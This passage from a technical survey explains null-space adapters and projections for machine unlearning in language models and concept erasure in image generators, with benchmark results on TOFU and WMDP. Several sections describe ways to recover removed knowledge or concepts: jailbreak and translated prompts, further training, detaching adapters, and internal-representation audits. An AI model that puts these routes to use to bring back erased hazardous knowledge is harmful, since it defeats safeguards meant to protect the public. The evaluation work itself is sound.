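‖EH_R‖² = Σ vᵢ‖Ewᵢ‖² ≤ γ‖E‖²,

because E is zero along every direction whose eigenvalue is γ or more. Taking square roots gives ‖EH_R‖ ≤ √γ‖E‖.

Suppose the retain set has two tokens, with outputs (4, 0.03) and (3, −0.04). The Gram matrix has eigenvalues 25 and 0.0025 along the two axes, so with γ = 0.01 only the second axis is near-null. Reversing the sign of the second component barely changes (4, 0.03), which becomes (4, −0.03), but it changes a forget token much more, from (1, 2) to (1, −2). The total change to the retained outputs is 0.1, within the bound of 0.2.

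The bound applies to one layer at a time. UUE computes all its projections from the original model, but an adapter in layer 12 slightly changes the input to layer 13. The bound does not limit how these changes build up through the frozen layers.

Other unlearning methods apply the constraint to ordinary LoRA adapters. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) projects a layer's input before it reaches the adapter. The method protects the main retained directions, up to 128 per layer, and trains the model to give a written refusal for every forgotten question. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that also process images, uses the r directions with the smallest eigenvalues, however large those are. UUE's fixed threshold gives a definite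 bound, but the number of available directions varies.

### Reinforcing the old answer and negating it

The obvious way to forget would be to move the forget outputs as far as possible from their old values, but that distance has no maximum. Wang and colleagues choose a definite point to aim for instead:

1. For each forget token, use gradient descent to find a small vector δ that, when added to h, makes the model more likely to give the original answer.
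2. Set a = h + δ, a representation that reinforces that answer.
3. Use −a as the target for the adapter's output.

If H_F and A_F contain the vectors h and a for all forget tokens, UUE minimises

‖(U + E)H_F + A_F‖² + λ‖E‖², subject to E = EN.

The constant λ penalises large changes. Setting the derivative to zero within the constraint gives the solution in one step:

E = −(UH_F + A_F) H_Fᵀ N (H_F H_Fᵀ N + λI)⁻¹.

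In a test on Phi-1.5B, the formula took 5.5% of UUE's running time, and the projections and targets took most of the rest. UUE was still faster than every other method in the comparison except its own low-rank variant.

Choosing a definite target helped. When the researchers removed 1% of TOFU's invented authors from Phi-1.5B, the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones was 0.32 with UUE and 0.71 with a version that used the same projection but only maximised the distance. However, the objective doesn't ensure that −a produces a sensible answer or contains less information than h.

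The low-rank variant, UUE-L, uses the same projections and targets but writes the change as

E = QPN,

where Q has r columns and P has r rows. Q and P start like the two matrices of an ordinary LoRA adapter, and gradient descent updates them in turn. In each layer of Llama-2-7B, a full U has 16.8 million entries, while Q and P together have 262,144 at r = 32. The developer can multiply P by N after training and store the result in place of P, so the projection adds nothing to the size of the finished adapter.

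### Reflection and projection

The penalty λ determines whether the adapter destroys information, as a case with one dimension and one forget token shows. Let h = a = 1, and suppose the retained data don't use this dimension at all. The adapter is a single number u, which starts at 1. UUE minimises

(u + 1)² + λ(u − 1)²,

and setting the derivative to zero gives

u = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1).

| λ | u | Output for h = 1 | Can the output be inverted? |
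|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | Yes, multiply by −1 |
| 0.5 | −1/3 | −1/3 | Yes, multiply by −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes, multiply by 2 |

A large change in a representation need not destroy any information. With λ = 0, a limiting case because UUE requires λ to be positive, the adapter is a reflection. It moves the output by 2, the largest change in the table, but loses no information. With λ = 1, the adapter is a projection, which moves the output by only 1 but sends every input to zero.

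The same holds in many dimensions if a = h for every token. Let g be an eigenvalue of N H_F H_Fᵀ N, which measures how strongly the forget outputs extend along one direction of the near-null space. The corresponding factor is (λ − g)/(λ + g), and U has an inverse unless some g exactly equals λ. Real targets include the added vectors δ, which change the numbers but would rarely make U exactly singular. A factor very close to zero could still lose information through rounding. All this is an inference from the formula, since Wang and colleagues don't discuss whether their adapter can be inverted.

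By contrast, *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses true projections. The method inserts P = I − QᵀQ after some feed-forward networks. The rows of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Before training, they are also at right angles to the hidden representations of 200 retained examples. The researchers chose projections partly because a later unlearning request can't undo an earlier one. Once a component is zero, another projection leaves it at zero, whereas two reflections along the same direction would restore the original vector.

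Wu and colleagues tested relearning by training a model on biology questions related to the forgotten ones. After five epochs, its accuracy on the forgotten topic was 0.383, compared with 0.506 for the best of the other methods. A projection can therefore make relearning harder while it stays in place, but unlearning trains only the projections, and someone with the files could delete them.

### Results on invented authors

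Wang and colleagues report these results on TOFU:

| Model and share forgotten | Version | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5B, 1% | Original | 0.003 | 0.521 | 0.953 | 0.929 |
| | Retrained | 1 | 0.499 | 0.438 | 0.932 |
| | UUE | 0.054 | 0.520 | 0.318 | 0.923 |
| Llama-2-7B, 1% | Original | 0.0005 | 0.627 | 0.952 | 0.982 |
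| | Retrained | 1 | 0.581 | 0.397 | 0.989 |
| | UUE | 0.027 | 0.614 | 0.456 | 0.911 |
| Phi-1.5B, 5% | Original | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.521 | 0.930 | 0.929 |
| | Retrained | 1 | 0.507 | 0.429 | 0.916 |
| | UUE | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.500 | 0.397 | 0.912 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | Original | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.634 | 0.973 | 0.982 |
| | Retrained | 1 | 0.561 | 0.398 | 0.980 |
| | UUE | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.579 | 0.482 | 0.889 |

UUE reproduces much less of the forgotten answers than the original model. It loses little retained knowledge on Phi-1.5B, but seven to nine points of overlap on Llama-2-7B. UUE-L has similar scores. Both have better forget quality than the other methods compared, but only UUE on Phi-1.5B passes the usual threshold of 0.05, by a small margin.

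UUE's forget quality stays near zero on the 5% task, partly because the test detects differences more easily with more questions. Every method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) also did worse on the 5% task than on the 1% task. But UUE's truth ratios still differ clearly from the retrained model's. Ju and colleagues also got a value near zero, 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, on a newer 8-billion-parameter model. In their comparison, NPO passed the test with 0.088 but reduced model utility from 0.63 to 0.10, so passing the test doesn't make a method useful.

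*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality also changes significantly when the test uses paraphrases instead of the original answers.

UUE's experiments don't include LoKU or ReGLU. Xiao and colleagues reported higher forget quality for ReGLU on all four of these tasks, although they used the retrained model to choose the best checkpoint.

Some of UUE's answers are not proper sentences. When asked where one forgotten author was born, the Phi-1.5B model produced "I can't reliably the birthplace." For a question about his other books, it began a sentence with a garbled version of his name and stopped partway. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such answers demonstrate forgetting but are not good responses. As with BLADE, garbled answers also make it easy to identify which questions are about forgotten data.

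### Results on hazardous knowledge

For WMDP, the comparison includes RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the benchmark. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Version | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5B | Original | 53.3 | 33.4 | 43.9 |
| | RMU | 45.7 | 31.7 | 41.0 |
| | UUE | 40.5 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
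| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| | RMU | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| | UUE | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 |
| | UUE-L | 35.8 | 33.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 47.2 | 70.8 | 63.1 |
| | RMU | 46.9 | 28.3 | 57.2 |
| | UUE | 31.6 | 22.9 | 59.0 |
| Yi-34B | Original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| | RMU | 51.2 | 29.0 | 70.6 |
| | UUE | 45.2 | 27.4 | 71.0 |

(The first two figures for the original Llama-3-8B look swapped, since the other models all do better on biosecurity than on cybersecurity.)

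UUE removes about 70% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance biosecurity score, but also a third of its above-chance MMLU score. Wang and colleagues say their MMLU evaluation focuses on topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, so some of this loss may be damage to knowledge of those topics. Utility falls much less on the two larger models, by 4.1 points on Llama-3-8B and 1.6 on Yi-34B, but Yi-34B still answers 45% of the biosecurity questions correctly.

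UUE's advantage over RMU on Zephyr-7B is doubtful. Li and colleagues had used RMU to bring the same model down to 29.3% on biosecurity with an MMLU loss of only 1.5 points, which is better than UUE on both measures. RMU's scores evidently depend a lot on how researchers set it up, since Ju and colleagues report that it left the model at 24.7% on biosecurity and 23.0% on MMLU, which means the model had stopped working.

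Ju and colleagues' method did better than UUE on Zephyr-7B. It lowered biosecurity accuracy from 63.6% to 27.3%, while MMLU fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. A null-space constraint can therefore allow strong forgetting with little loss of utility on this model. But Ju and colleagues also trained on a retention loss, and their adapters had different positions and targets from UUE's, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the better result.

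### Layers, threshold and penalty

Wang and colleagues varied the settings on Phi-1.5B with 1% of the authors forgotten:

| Setting | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap, forgotten | Overlap, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 10–15, γ = 0.01 (default) | 0.054 | 0.520 | 0.318 | 0.923 |
| Layers 1–6 | 0.029 | 0.458 | 0.392 | 0.672 |
| Layers 18–23 | 0.006 | 0.517 | 0.655 | 0.920 |
| γ = 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.521 | 0.332 | 0.923 |
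| γ = 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.504 | 0.315 | 0.908 |

The choice of layers matters most. Adapters in the first six layers badly damage retained knowledge, probably because every later layer receives the changed vectors. Adapters in the late layers do little harm but leave intact most of the answers they are meant to remove, perhaps because the model has already added the answer to the vector x by then, where the adapter can't reach it.

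Raising the threshold γ from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the bound about three times as loose, but lowers model utility by only 0.016 and barely increases forgetting. With a higher penalty λ, the model keeps more utility but forgets less.

Replacing N with the identity matrix, so that the adapter could change every direction, sharply reduced utility and overlap on retained answers, and also lowered forget quality. This is good evidence that the projection contributes something beyond the penalty on large changes. Experiments by Ju and colleagues suggest that projection alone may not be enough. When they removed their retention loss but kept the projection, overlap on retained answers fell from 0.96 to 0.30 and model utility fell to zero. Their projection covered at most 128 directions per layer, estimated from one token per example, so much of the space was unprotected. UUE uses every retained token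 and has no separate retention loss.

### Protection beyond the sample

UUE's bound covers only the vectors in H_R. If another text's vectors have a large component along a near-null direction, UUE may change them as much as it changes the forget set. Suppose a medical term absent from the retain set has the output (1, 2) in the two-dimensional example. The adapter turns it into (1, −2), as it does with the forget token, and still satisfies the bound on both retained tokens.

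The TOFU results partly test UUE on data it was built to protect. Its retain set there combines questions about the other invented authors with Wikipedia text, so the overlap score for retained authors comes from the same questions that define the near-null space. On WMDP, the experiments use Wikipedia text as the retain set but measure utility on exam questions. The larger utility loss on Zephyr-7B is consistent with weaker protection outside the retain set, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

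A replication of AlphaEdit, a fact-editing method, gives clearer evidence. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) applied 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and checked questions about closely related subjects whose answers should have stayed the same. The score fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, even though the edits lay in the near-null space of 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Overall performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but got worse after about 5,000. Wang and colleagues tested UUE on one forget set at a time, so it is unclear how it would handle a long series of requests.

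The UUE experiments tested how much general text the method needs by reducing the number of Wikipedia samples in the retain set. Utility and retained overlap held up under moderate reductions but fell under larger ones, while forgetting hardly changed. The formula suggests two possible reasons for the fall. A smaller sample covers fewer kinds of text. Its Gram matrix also has smaller eigenvalues, because each eigenvalue is a sum over tokens, so more directions fall below the fixed threshold and lose their protection. A developer who changes the size of the retain set would therefore also need to adjust γ or divide the Gram matrix by the number of tokens.

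The amount of retained text may matter less for methods that use it in a loss. *RA²* (2026) reduced its retain set from 500 Wikipedia examples to 25, showing each one more often, and MMLU varied between 52.9% and 56.6% with no steady decline. But a broad exam like MMLU can miss damage close to the forgotten topic. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* found significant over-forgetting when it tested retained questions at several distances from the topic, including some that merely share a word with it. For a model that should forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster, one such question is how deep the Challenger Deep ocean trench is.

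### When forgotten and retained text overlap

Adding text close to the forget set would protect neighbouring knowledge, but it can also prevent forgetting. Since E = EN, the change to the forget outputs is

EH_F = E(NH_F).

Only the part of a forget output that lies in the near-null space can trigger a change. In the earlier example, a forget output of (5, 0) lies entirely along the protected axis, so no permitted change affects it. If this were true of every forget output, NH_F would be zero and UUE could do nothing.

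The conflict also affects methods that don't use projections. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) replaced Wikipedia text with WMDP's biology and cybersecurity retain sets, which come from the same sources as the forget sets. Adaptive RMU then became almost ineffective in every layer. In biology, the average overlap between the forget and retain sets was 20.8% for single words and 5.5% for pairs of words.

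Suitable neighbouring text can also be hard to find. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* notes that unlearning requests often concern private information or rare behaviour, and that the company running the model has little similar data. It finds that existing methods work poorly when such data are scarce. Developers who use UUE would have to find text close enough to protect related knowledge but different enough to allow forgetting.

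### Membership, removal and relearning

Wang and colleagues ran one membership test, on Phi-1.5B with 1% of the authors forgotten. The score is higher when the forgotten examples look less like training data. It rose from 0.439 in the original model to 0.637 with UUE and 0.615 with UUE-L, compared with 0.613 for RMU. They treat higher scores as better but don't give one for the retrained model, so the increase could mean either successful forgetting or an overshoot. They caution that such tests are unreliable for language models and say they don't claim a formal privacy guarantee.

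The UUE paper does not test what happens when someone removes the adapter or trains the model further, although it states that removing U restores the block's original computation. It criticises methods that steer an unchanged model, arguing that adversarial questions may still elicit the forgotten knowledge. But UUE also leaves the original weights unchanged, and its evaluation includes no adversarial questions.

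Ju and colleagues did test their own method with such questions. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions stayed below 25% when they were translated into three other languages, and jailbreak prompts raised it to at most 26.6%. On cybersecurity, the prompts raised accuracy to at most 29.5%. These results apply to attackers who can only send questions, and the paper has no relearning test either.

Further training could also weaken UUE's protection of retained data, because the near-null space depends on the vectors the frozen model produces. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves a related result about a model's output layer. Two models can have different hidden representations but identical predictions if the output layer removes the difference. After a single training step on that layer, the difference can affect the predictions.

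## Small adapters that remove concepts from image generators

Adapters and linear edits can also stop an image generator from drawing a cartoon character or a nude body, or from imitating an artist's style. Researchers call this concept erasure.

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it in each of a few dozen steps until a picture remains. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current image, guided by the prompt. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into an embedding vector c. The network's cross-attention layers multiply c by one matrix to produce a key, W_k c, and by another to produce a value, W_v c. Each region of the image has its own query vector. The better a region's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the layer adds to the region.

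### An adapter with one dimension

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, freeze the network and attach two vectors to each of its linear and convolutional layers. If the frozen layer computes Wx, the adapted layer returns

y = Wx + (v_reg · x) v_sig.

The dot product v_reg · x sets how much of v_sig the layer adds. The two vectors form a LoRA adapter of rank 1, with v_sig as B and v_reg as the only row of A. The vectors for one concept add about 0.05% to the model's parameter count. Adapters with two, four or eight dimensions gave much the same results when the researchers erased Mickey Mouse.

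Let ε(c) be the frozen network's noise prediction for the prompt c, and ε_M(c) the prediction with the adapter attached. The developer chooses a surrogate prompt to stand in for the target, usually the empty prompt. The erasing loss is the average over noisy images of

‖ε_M(target) − [ε(surrogate) − η(ε(target) − ε(surrogate))]‖².

Suppose that at one point in the image the frozen network predicts 3 for "Snoopy" and 1 for the empty prompt, which is the surrogate. With η = 1, the adapter's training target is 1 − (3 − 1) = −1. Training therefore moves the prediction for "Snoopy" from 3 toward −1, past the surrogate's value of 1.

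This loss alone distorts pictures of other things, so Lyu and colleagues add *latent anchoring*. They sample other embeddings and train the adapter to leave the network's predictions for them unchanged. The probability of sampling an embedding c is proportional to

(1 − |cos(c, c_target)|)^α.

With α = 1, an embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to "Snoopy" has a weight of 0.1, and one with a similarity of 0.2 has a weight of 0.8. Training therefore protects the distant concept eight times as often. Synonyms get little protection because they should disappear along with the name. The samples replace a retain set, so the developer doesn't need to collect images or write prompts.

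### Scaling the adapter to the prompt

A developer can attach several adapters at once, and their outputs add up. To keep a Van Gogh adapter from altering a picture of a dog, Lyu and colleagues multiply each adapter's output by

γ = max(s_f, s_t).

The score s_f is the similarity between the whole prompt and the concept's name, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares texts and images. The score s_t is the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt. For one long prompt about a night sky in the style of Van Gogh, s_f is only 0.46, but γ is 1 because the prompt contains the full name. If a prompt described the style without naming the artist, γ would depend on s_f alone, and the erasure could be weaker.

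γ changes with the prompt, so a developer who merges the adapter into the weights loses this scaling. Some adapters for language models also depend on the input in this way.

### Erasure and preservation

For each concept, Lyu and colleagues generated 800 images from 80 prompt templates. They measured erasure by the images' CLIP similarity to the concept's name, and by how often CLIP matched an image to the surrogate instead of the target. To measure the effect on other concepts, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the edited model's images and the original model's. The table shows the results of erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a publicly available generator. Apart from the adapter, the three methods in the table all fine-tune the network's own weights.

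| Method | Similarity to "Snoopy" | Matched to surrogate (%) | Change in Mickey (FID) | Change in dogs (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| ESD | 44.5 | 77.6 | 129.1 | 45.9 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.8 | 5.5 | 110.9 | 96.4 |
| Selective Amnesia | 64.6 | 0.3 | 53.6 | 75.7 |
| One-dimensional adapter | 55.5 | 20.1 | 28.4 | 10.1 |

The adapter changes other pictures far less than the alternatives, but CLIP still matches four-fifths of its "Snoopy" images to Snoopy. Lyu and colleagues consider the erasure sufficient because the character is missing from their sample images. They attribute the lower similarity scores of more aggressive versions to changes in the background. They may be right, but a few samples can't show how often the character still appears in 800 images.

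Both protections, anchoring and scaling, weaken erasure by these measures. When the researchers erased Mickey Mouse without them, CLIP matched 78.9% of the images to the surrogate, compared with 13.5% with both. The FID for Snoopy was 103.5 without the protections and 31.3 with them.

The adapters still preserve other concepts better than the other methods do as more adapters are added. After Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob were removed, the FID for Pikachu was 33 with the adapters and between 103 and 168 with the other methods. Image quality on 30,000 ordinary captions hardly changed.

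Lyu and colleagues recommend doubling the adapter's strength to erase artistic styles. Erasing Van Gogh lowered the images' similarity to his name from 74.0 to 51.8, while similarity for Picasso fell only from 70.2 to 69.0. For nudity, they doubled the strength and trained five times as long, and a detector then found 85.3% fewer exposed body parts. An adapter can also target one memorised painting. *The Starry Night* fell to 0.09 on a copy-detection score, where higher means closer to the original model's image, while two other Van Gogh paintings stayed above 0.8.

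### Moving an adapter to another model

Lyu and colleagues trained adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached them, without retraining, to version 1.5 and three popular community fine-tunes. This probably works because the models have layers of the same shape and weights that started from similar values, so v_reg and v_sig still point in useful directions. A model with layers of a different size would need new adapters.

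The claimed time saving comes from reusing the same adapters across models. Training an adapter for one concept takes 1.2 hours on one processor, while ESD takes 0.7 hours per concept and must be repeated for each model. Erasing 20 concepts from one model would therefore take 24 hours with adapters and 14 with ESD. For five models, the adapters would still take 24 hours, while ESD would take 70.

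The evidence that transferred adapters work consists of sample images. In some of them, a cat with human features became a person who still had cat ears. A nudity adapter had too little effect on a community model until the researchers doubled its strength. A developer would therefore have to retest each adapter on each new model, even if the adapter needs no retraining.

### Editing the attention weights by formula

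Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the existing key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers instead of adding a component (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*). It uses a formula that takes less than a minute to apply and, like LEACE, requires no gradient training.

Let W₀ be one of the original matrices, E the list of embeddings to erase and P the list to preserve. For each target c_i, the developer picks a replacement c_i*, such as "art" for an artist's name. The new matrix W minimises

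Σ_E ‖Wc_i − W₀c_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wc_j − W₀c_j‖².

The solution has the same form as EUL's fusion formula:

W = (Σ_E W₀c_i*c_iᵀ + Σ_P W₀c_jc_jᵀ)(Σ_E c_ic_iᵀ + Σ_P c_jc_jᵀ)⁻¹.

In the original tests on ten kinds of object, UCE lowered the share of images that a classifier recognised as the target from 78.2% to 2.6%. Accuracy on the other nine objects was 79.8%, slightly higher than before. Gandikota and colleagues also erased 100 artists with little loss of image quality. Erasing 500 raised the general FID from 14.5 to 72.4, even though the formula explicitly preserved the other artists on their list. UCE is still used as a baseline, for example in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026).

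### Why a best fit can damage preserved concepts

UCE minimises the sum of the erasure and preservation errors, so its solution can include an error on a preserved concept. The inverse in the formula exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole space, which a short list can't do. *Empty SPACE* (2026) gives the objective with a third term that guarantees an inverse. In TIME, an earlier method that UCE generalises, the corresponding term is λ‖W − W₀‖², which penalises any change to the matrix.

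Suppose the matrix has a single row, (1, 1). The target embedding is (1, 1), with a desired output of 0, and the preserved embedding is (1, 0). With TIME's penalty and λ = 1, the best fit is W = (0.6, 0.2). The target's output falls from 2 to 0.8, short of the desired 0, and the preserved output falls from 1 to 0.6.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove that the damage to a preserved concept can be at least a fixed fraction of the change to the target, and that this fraction grows with the overlap between the two concepts' embeddings. In the example, the fraction is one-third (0.4/1.2).

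Their method uses two projections. The first, which is optional, chooses the replacement c* by projecting the target embedding onto the space spanned by several safe concepts. The second restricts the change ΔW so that it has no effect on any preserved embedding. If n is the part of the target embedding at right angles to all the preserved ones, the change for a single target is

ΔW = W₀(c* − c)nᵀ / ‖n‖².

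In the example, n is (0, 1) and the change is (0, −2), so the new row is (1, −1). The target's output is now exactly 0 and the preserved output is still 1.

The restriction protects only the listed concepts and their combinations. For example, the original model maps the unlisted embedding (0, 1) to 1, while the best fit maps it to 0.2 and the double projection maps it to −1. The formula also divides by the length of n, so a target that nearly lies in the preserved space requires a very large change. If n is zero, the method can't erase the target at all, which is the same conflict that limits UUE.

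Zhang and colleagues compared the method with UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on FLUX, a newer generator. All figures are percentages. The last two columns give the accuracy lost on the other objects or styles.

| Test | Target recognised: original | UCE | Double projection | Loss on others: UCE | Double projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, ten objects | 85.9 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
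| Stable Diffusion, five styles | 79.5 | 14.5 | 11.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| FLUX, ten objects | 90.6 | 23.9 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The double projection does better than UCE on every average, though a few objects account for much of the difference on Stable Diffusion. UCE left golf balls recognisable in 56% of images, and more than half of its total loss on other objects came from erasing cassette players and churches. The two methods perform similarly on styles.

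Preservation is still imperfect because the guarantee covers only the listed embeddings, and the text encoder changes these by adding a vector for each token's position and then mixing the tokens together. If ΔWc = 0 for a listed embedding c but the layer receives c + q, its output changes by ΔWq. On FLUX, Zhang and colleagues avoided the position vectors by editing the encoder's embedding layers.

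### Whether the concept is still in the model

All these results come from asking for the target in a prompt. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) criticises tests that check only the target's name. If a developer erases "vehicle", the model should also stop drawing cars and red cars.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), including two of UCE's designers, tested whether erased concepts could return under other conditions. They distinguish between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that destroy its ability to draw the concept. The UCE model drew the target in 4.4% of images with ordinary prompts, but in 22% to 71% under five harder kinds of test. This is consistent with UCE's design, which changes only how words enter the network.

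Methods that removed a concept more thoroughly did more damage to unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent and STEREO, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, kept the concept below 7% when the researchers searched for inputs that would bring it back. But accuracy on unrelated concepts was about 52% with either method, compared with 75% with UCE. In another test of STEREO, the concept returned in 21% of images, so a developer can't rely on a single test to show that a concept is gone.

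Liu and Zhang (2025) found in *Erased or Dormant?* that concepts suppressed by UCE and ESD often returned after a little further training. Both later worked on the double projection, but their experiments with it measure only suppression and preservation.

In a more recent audit, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that recovery varied by concept. They altered the internal representations of models edited by six methods, without changing the weights or the prompts. After erasure with UCE, cats returned in 76% of images and bicycles in all of them, but Monet's style and Pikachu never did. Recovery was generally common for objects and nudity, and limited for most styles and copyrighted characters. For each case, these figures come from whichever of the test's two versions was more successful.

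The test also supplies information from the original model, so a cat that reappears may come partly from that information and not only from what the edited model retained. Failure to recover Monet's style doesn't show that the style is gone, because a different intervention might succeed. Shi and colleagues present the audit as evidence that a model can stop drawing a concept and still respond to internal signals for that concept.

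### When anyone can download the generator

None of these audits includes the one-dimensional adapter, but anyone with the files can restore every erased concept by detaching it. Gandikota and colleagues similarly note that users can easily disable safety filters when a generator's code and weights are public.

Stable Diffusion's weights are public, so a user can download the original model instead of detaching the adapter. This also gets around UCE and the double projection. For a public generator, these methods control only the copies that a particular company runs or distributes.

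That control can still be useful. A website that hosts many community models could attach the same adapters to all of them, and visitors who only send prompts couldn't remove the adapters. For a generator that people will run on their own computers, the developer would have to edit the weights before the first release and never publish the originals. How much of the concept users could then recover would depend on what the edit had left in the weights.

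## O3, adapters switched on by a detector

The one-dimensional adapters for image generators act more strongly when a prompt resembles the erased concept. O3 does something similar for language models, but uses a separately trained detector to measure the resemblance. Gao, Wang and colleagues designed it for developers who receive successive unlearning requests and have no retained data (*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*).

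Each new round of unlearning can further damage the rest of the model and undo earlier forgetting. When *FIT to Forget* (2026) applied gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B, accuracy on both forgotten and retained material had fallen sharply after only 25 successive requests. Gao and colleagues used SOPO, which trains all the model's weights so that it gives refusals or random answers, to remove ten of TOFU's invented authors over five requests. Accuracy on retained authors fell from 84.2% after the first request to 75.2% after the fifth, while accuracy on the forgotten ones rose from 24.4% to 54.2%.

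SOPO had plenty of retained data in that test. With only a tenth of it, the accuracy of a related method, SOGD, on retained authors dropped from 82.3% to 40.7%. Unrelated data are a poor substitute. When commonsense questions replaced 90% of the retained science questions, every method lost much of its accuracy on retained science. EUL and BLADE, which can also handle repeated requests, train on retained data each time.

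### One adapter for all requests

O3 freezes LLaMA2-7B and trains a rank-8 LoRA adapter to give a refusal, or a randomly chosen option if the question is multiple choice. For each later request, training continues from the previous adapter, with an added penalty. In the notation used so far, where the adapter adds BAx to a layer's output, the loss for request t is

L = L_answer + λ‖B_{t−1}ᵀB_t‖², with λ = 0.1.

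The paper swaps the letters A and B. The penalty is zero when every column of the new B is orthogonal to every column of the old B.

Suppose two rank-one adapters have columns B₁ = (1, 0) and B₂ = (0, 1) and the same row, A = (1, 0). The columns are at right angles, so the penalty is zero. For the input x = (2, 1), which belongs to the first request, the first adapter adds (2, 0) and the second adds (0, 2). Orthogonality keeps the two additions in different directions, but, like ReGLU's penalty, it doesn't stop the second adapter from responding to the first request's data. If both adapters are attached and the next layer subtracts the second component from the first, their effects cancel.

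To have no effect on x, the second adapter would need a row such as (1, −2), which gives zero for (2, 1). *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* imposes this kind of condition. Its method stores the main directions of the activations that earlier forget sets produced, and removes the part of each weight update that lies along them. On TOFU and another benchmark, the same unlearning objectives preserved more utility with the projection than without it, and forgetting was no weaker.

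Another difficulty is that O3 keeps only the latest adapter. In the example, the layer would add (0, 2) after the second request, and the earlier change of (2, 0) would be gone. The data from the first request stays forgotten only if the new adapter also disrupts answers about it, which is plausible because every request trains the model towards similar refusals or random options. *ICCU* (2026) describes O3 as having a separate adapter for each request, but Gao and colleagues state that they use a single one for efficiency. They don't report separate scores for earlier requests, so it's hard to tell how much of the earlier forgetting survives.

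The effect of removing the penalty varied by dataset. On school science questions, accuracy on forgotten material rose from 9.3% to 15.3%. On CLINC150, where the model classifies what a user wants, forgetting was about the same, but accuracy on retained categories fell from 97.0% to 21.8%. The science difference may be partly noise, since the paper reports 9.3% for the rank-8 adapter in one experiment and 16.3% in another.

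### How the detector scores an input

The detector is RoBERTa-large, a smaller language model that turns text into vectors. For each request, Gao and colleagues train a new LoRA adapter on RoBERTa, using 80% of the forget set.

They make a copy of each text with 15% of its tokens masked. At every layer, they compare the masked copy with all the complete texts in the batch and convert the similarities into probabilities. The loss is the entropy of these probabilities, which is lowest when the masked copy resembles only one complete text. That text doesn't have to be the one it was copied from, though the original normally starts out as the closest. A second loss, for predicting the masked words, helps RoBERTa keep its general knowledge of language.

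To score a new input x, the detector:

1. computes, at each layer, the Mahalanobis distance between x and the average forgotten text, which counts a difference for less along directions in which those texts vary a lot;
2. finds the single forgotten text most similar to x and subtracts 1,000 times their cosine similarity from the distance;
3. collects the results from all layers in a vector s(x) and calculates how far it lies outside a sphere fitted around the forgotten texts: d(x) = ‖s(x) − c‖ − R, where c is the centre and R the radius.

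The comparison with individual texts requires the holder to keep vectors computed from most of the forget set, even after deleting the texts.

O3 then turns d(x) into a weight. Let p be the share of forgotten texts expected to have a smaller distance than x, and p′ the same share for the point equally far on the other side of the median. The weight is

w = σ(10 × (1 − |p − p′|)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

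The adapted layer returns W₀x + wBAx, using the highest weight from any request's detector.

An input at the median distance has p = p′ = 0.5 and a weight of almost 1. At a distance that only 1% of forgotten texts exceed, the weight is about 0.55 if the distribution is symmetric. But σ(0) is 0.5, so even a completely unrelated input gets the adapter at half strength. The paper says low weights effectively detach the adapter, but this formula never gives a weight low enough to do that.

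According to the formula, replacing the factor 10 with 1 would confine every weight to between 0.50 and 0.73, yet this change barely affected the science results. Accuracy on the forgotten data was 10.0% instead of 9.3%, and accuracy on the retained data stayed at about 91%. Either the code differs from the formula or the adapter itself must do much of the selecting between forgotten and retained data. The ablations don't include a test with the adapter always fully on, which would settle the question.

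The O3 paper includes results for a hard switch, which turns the adapter on only when d(x) falls within the range found in the forget set. With this switch, accuracy on forgotten science questions rose to 38.0%. This is puzzling because the range covers every question in the forget set, so the adapter should turn on for all of them.

### Results on three tasks

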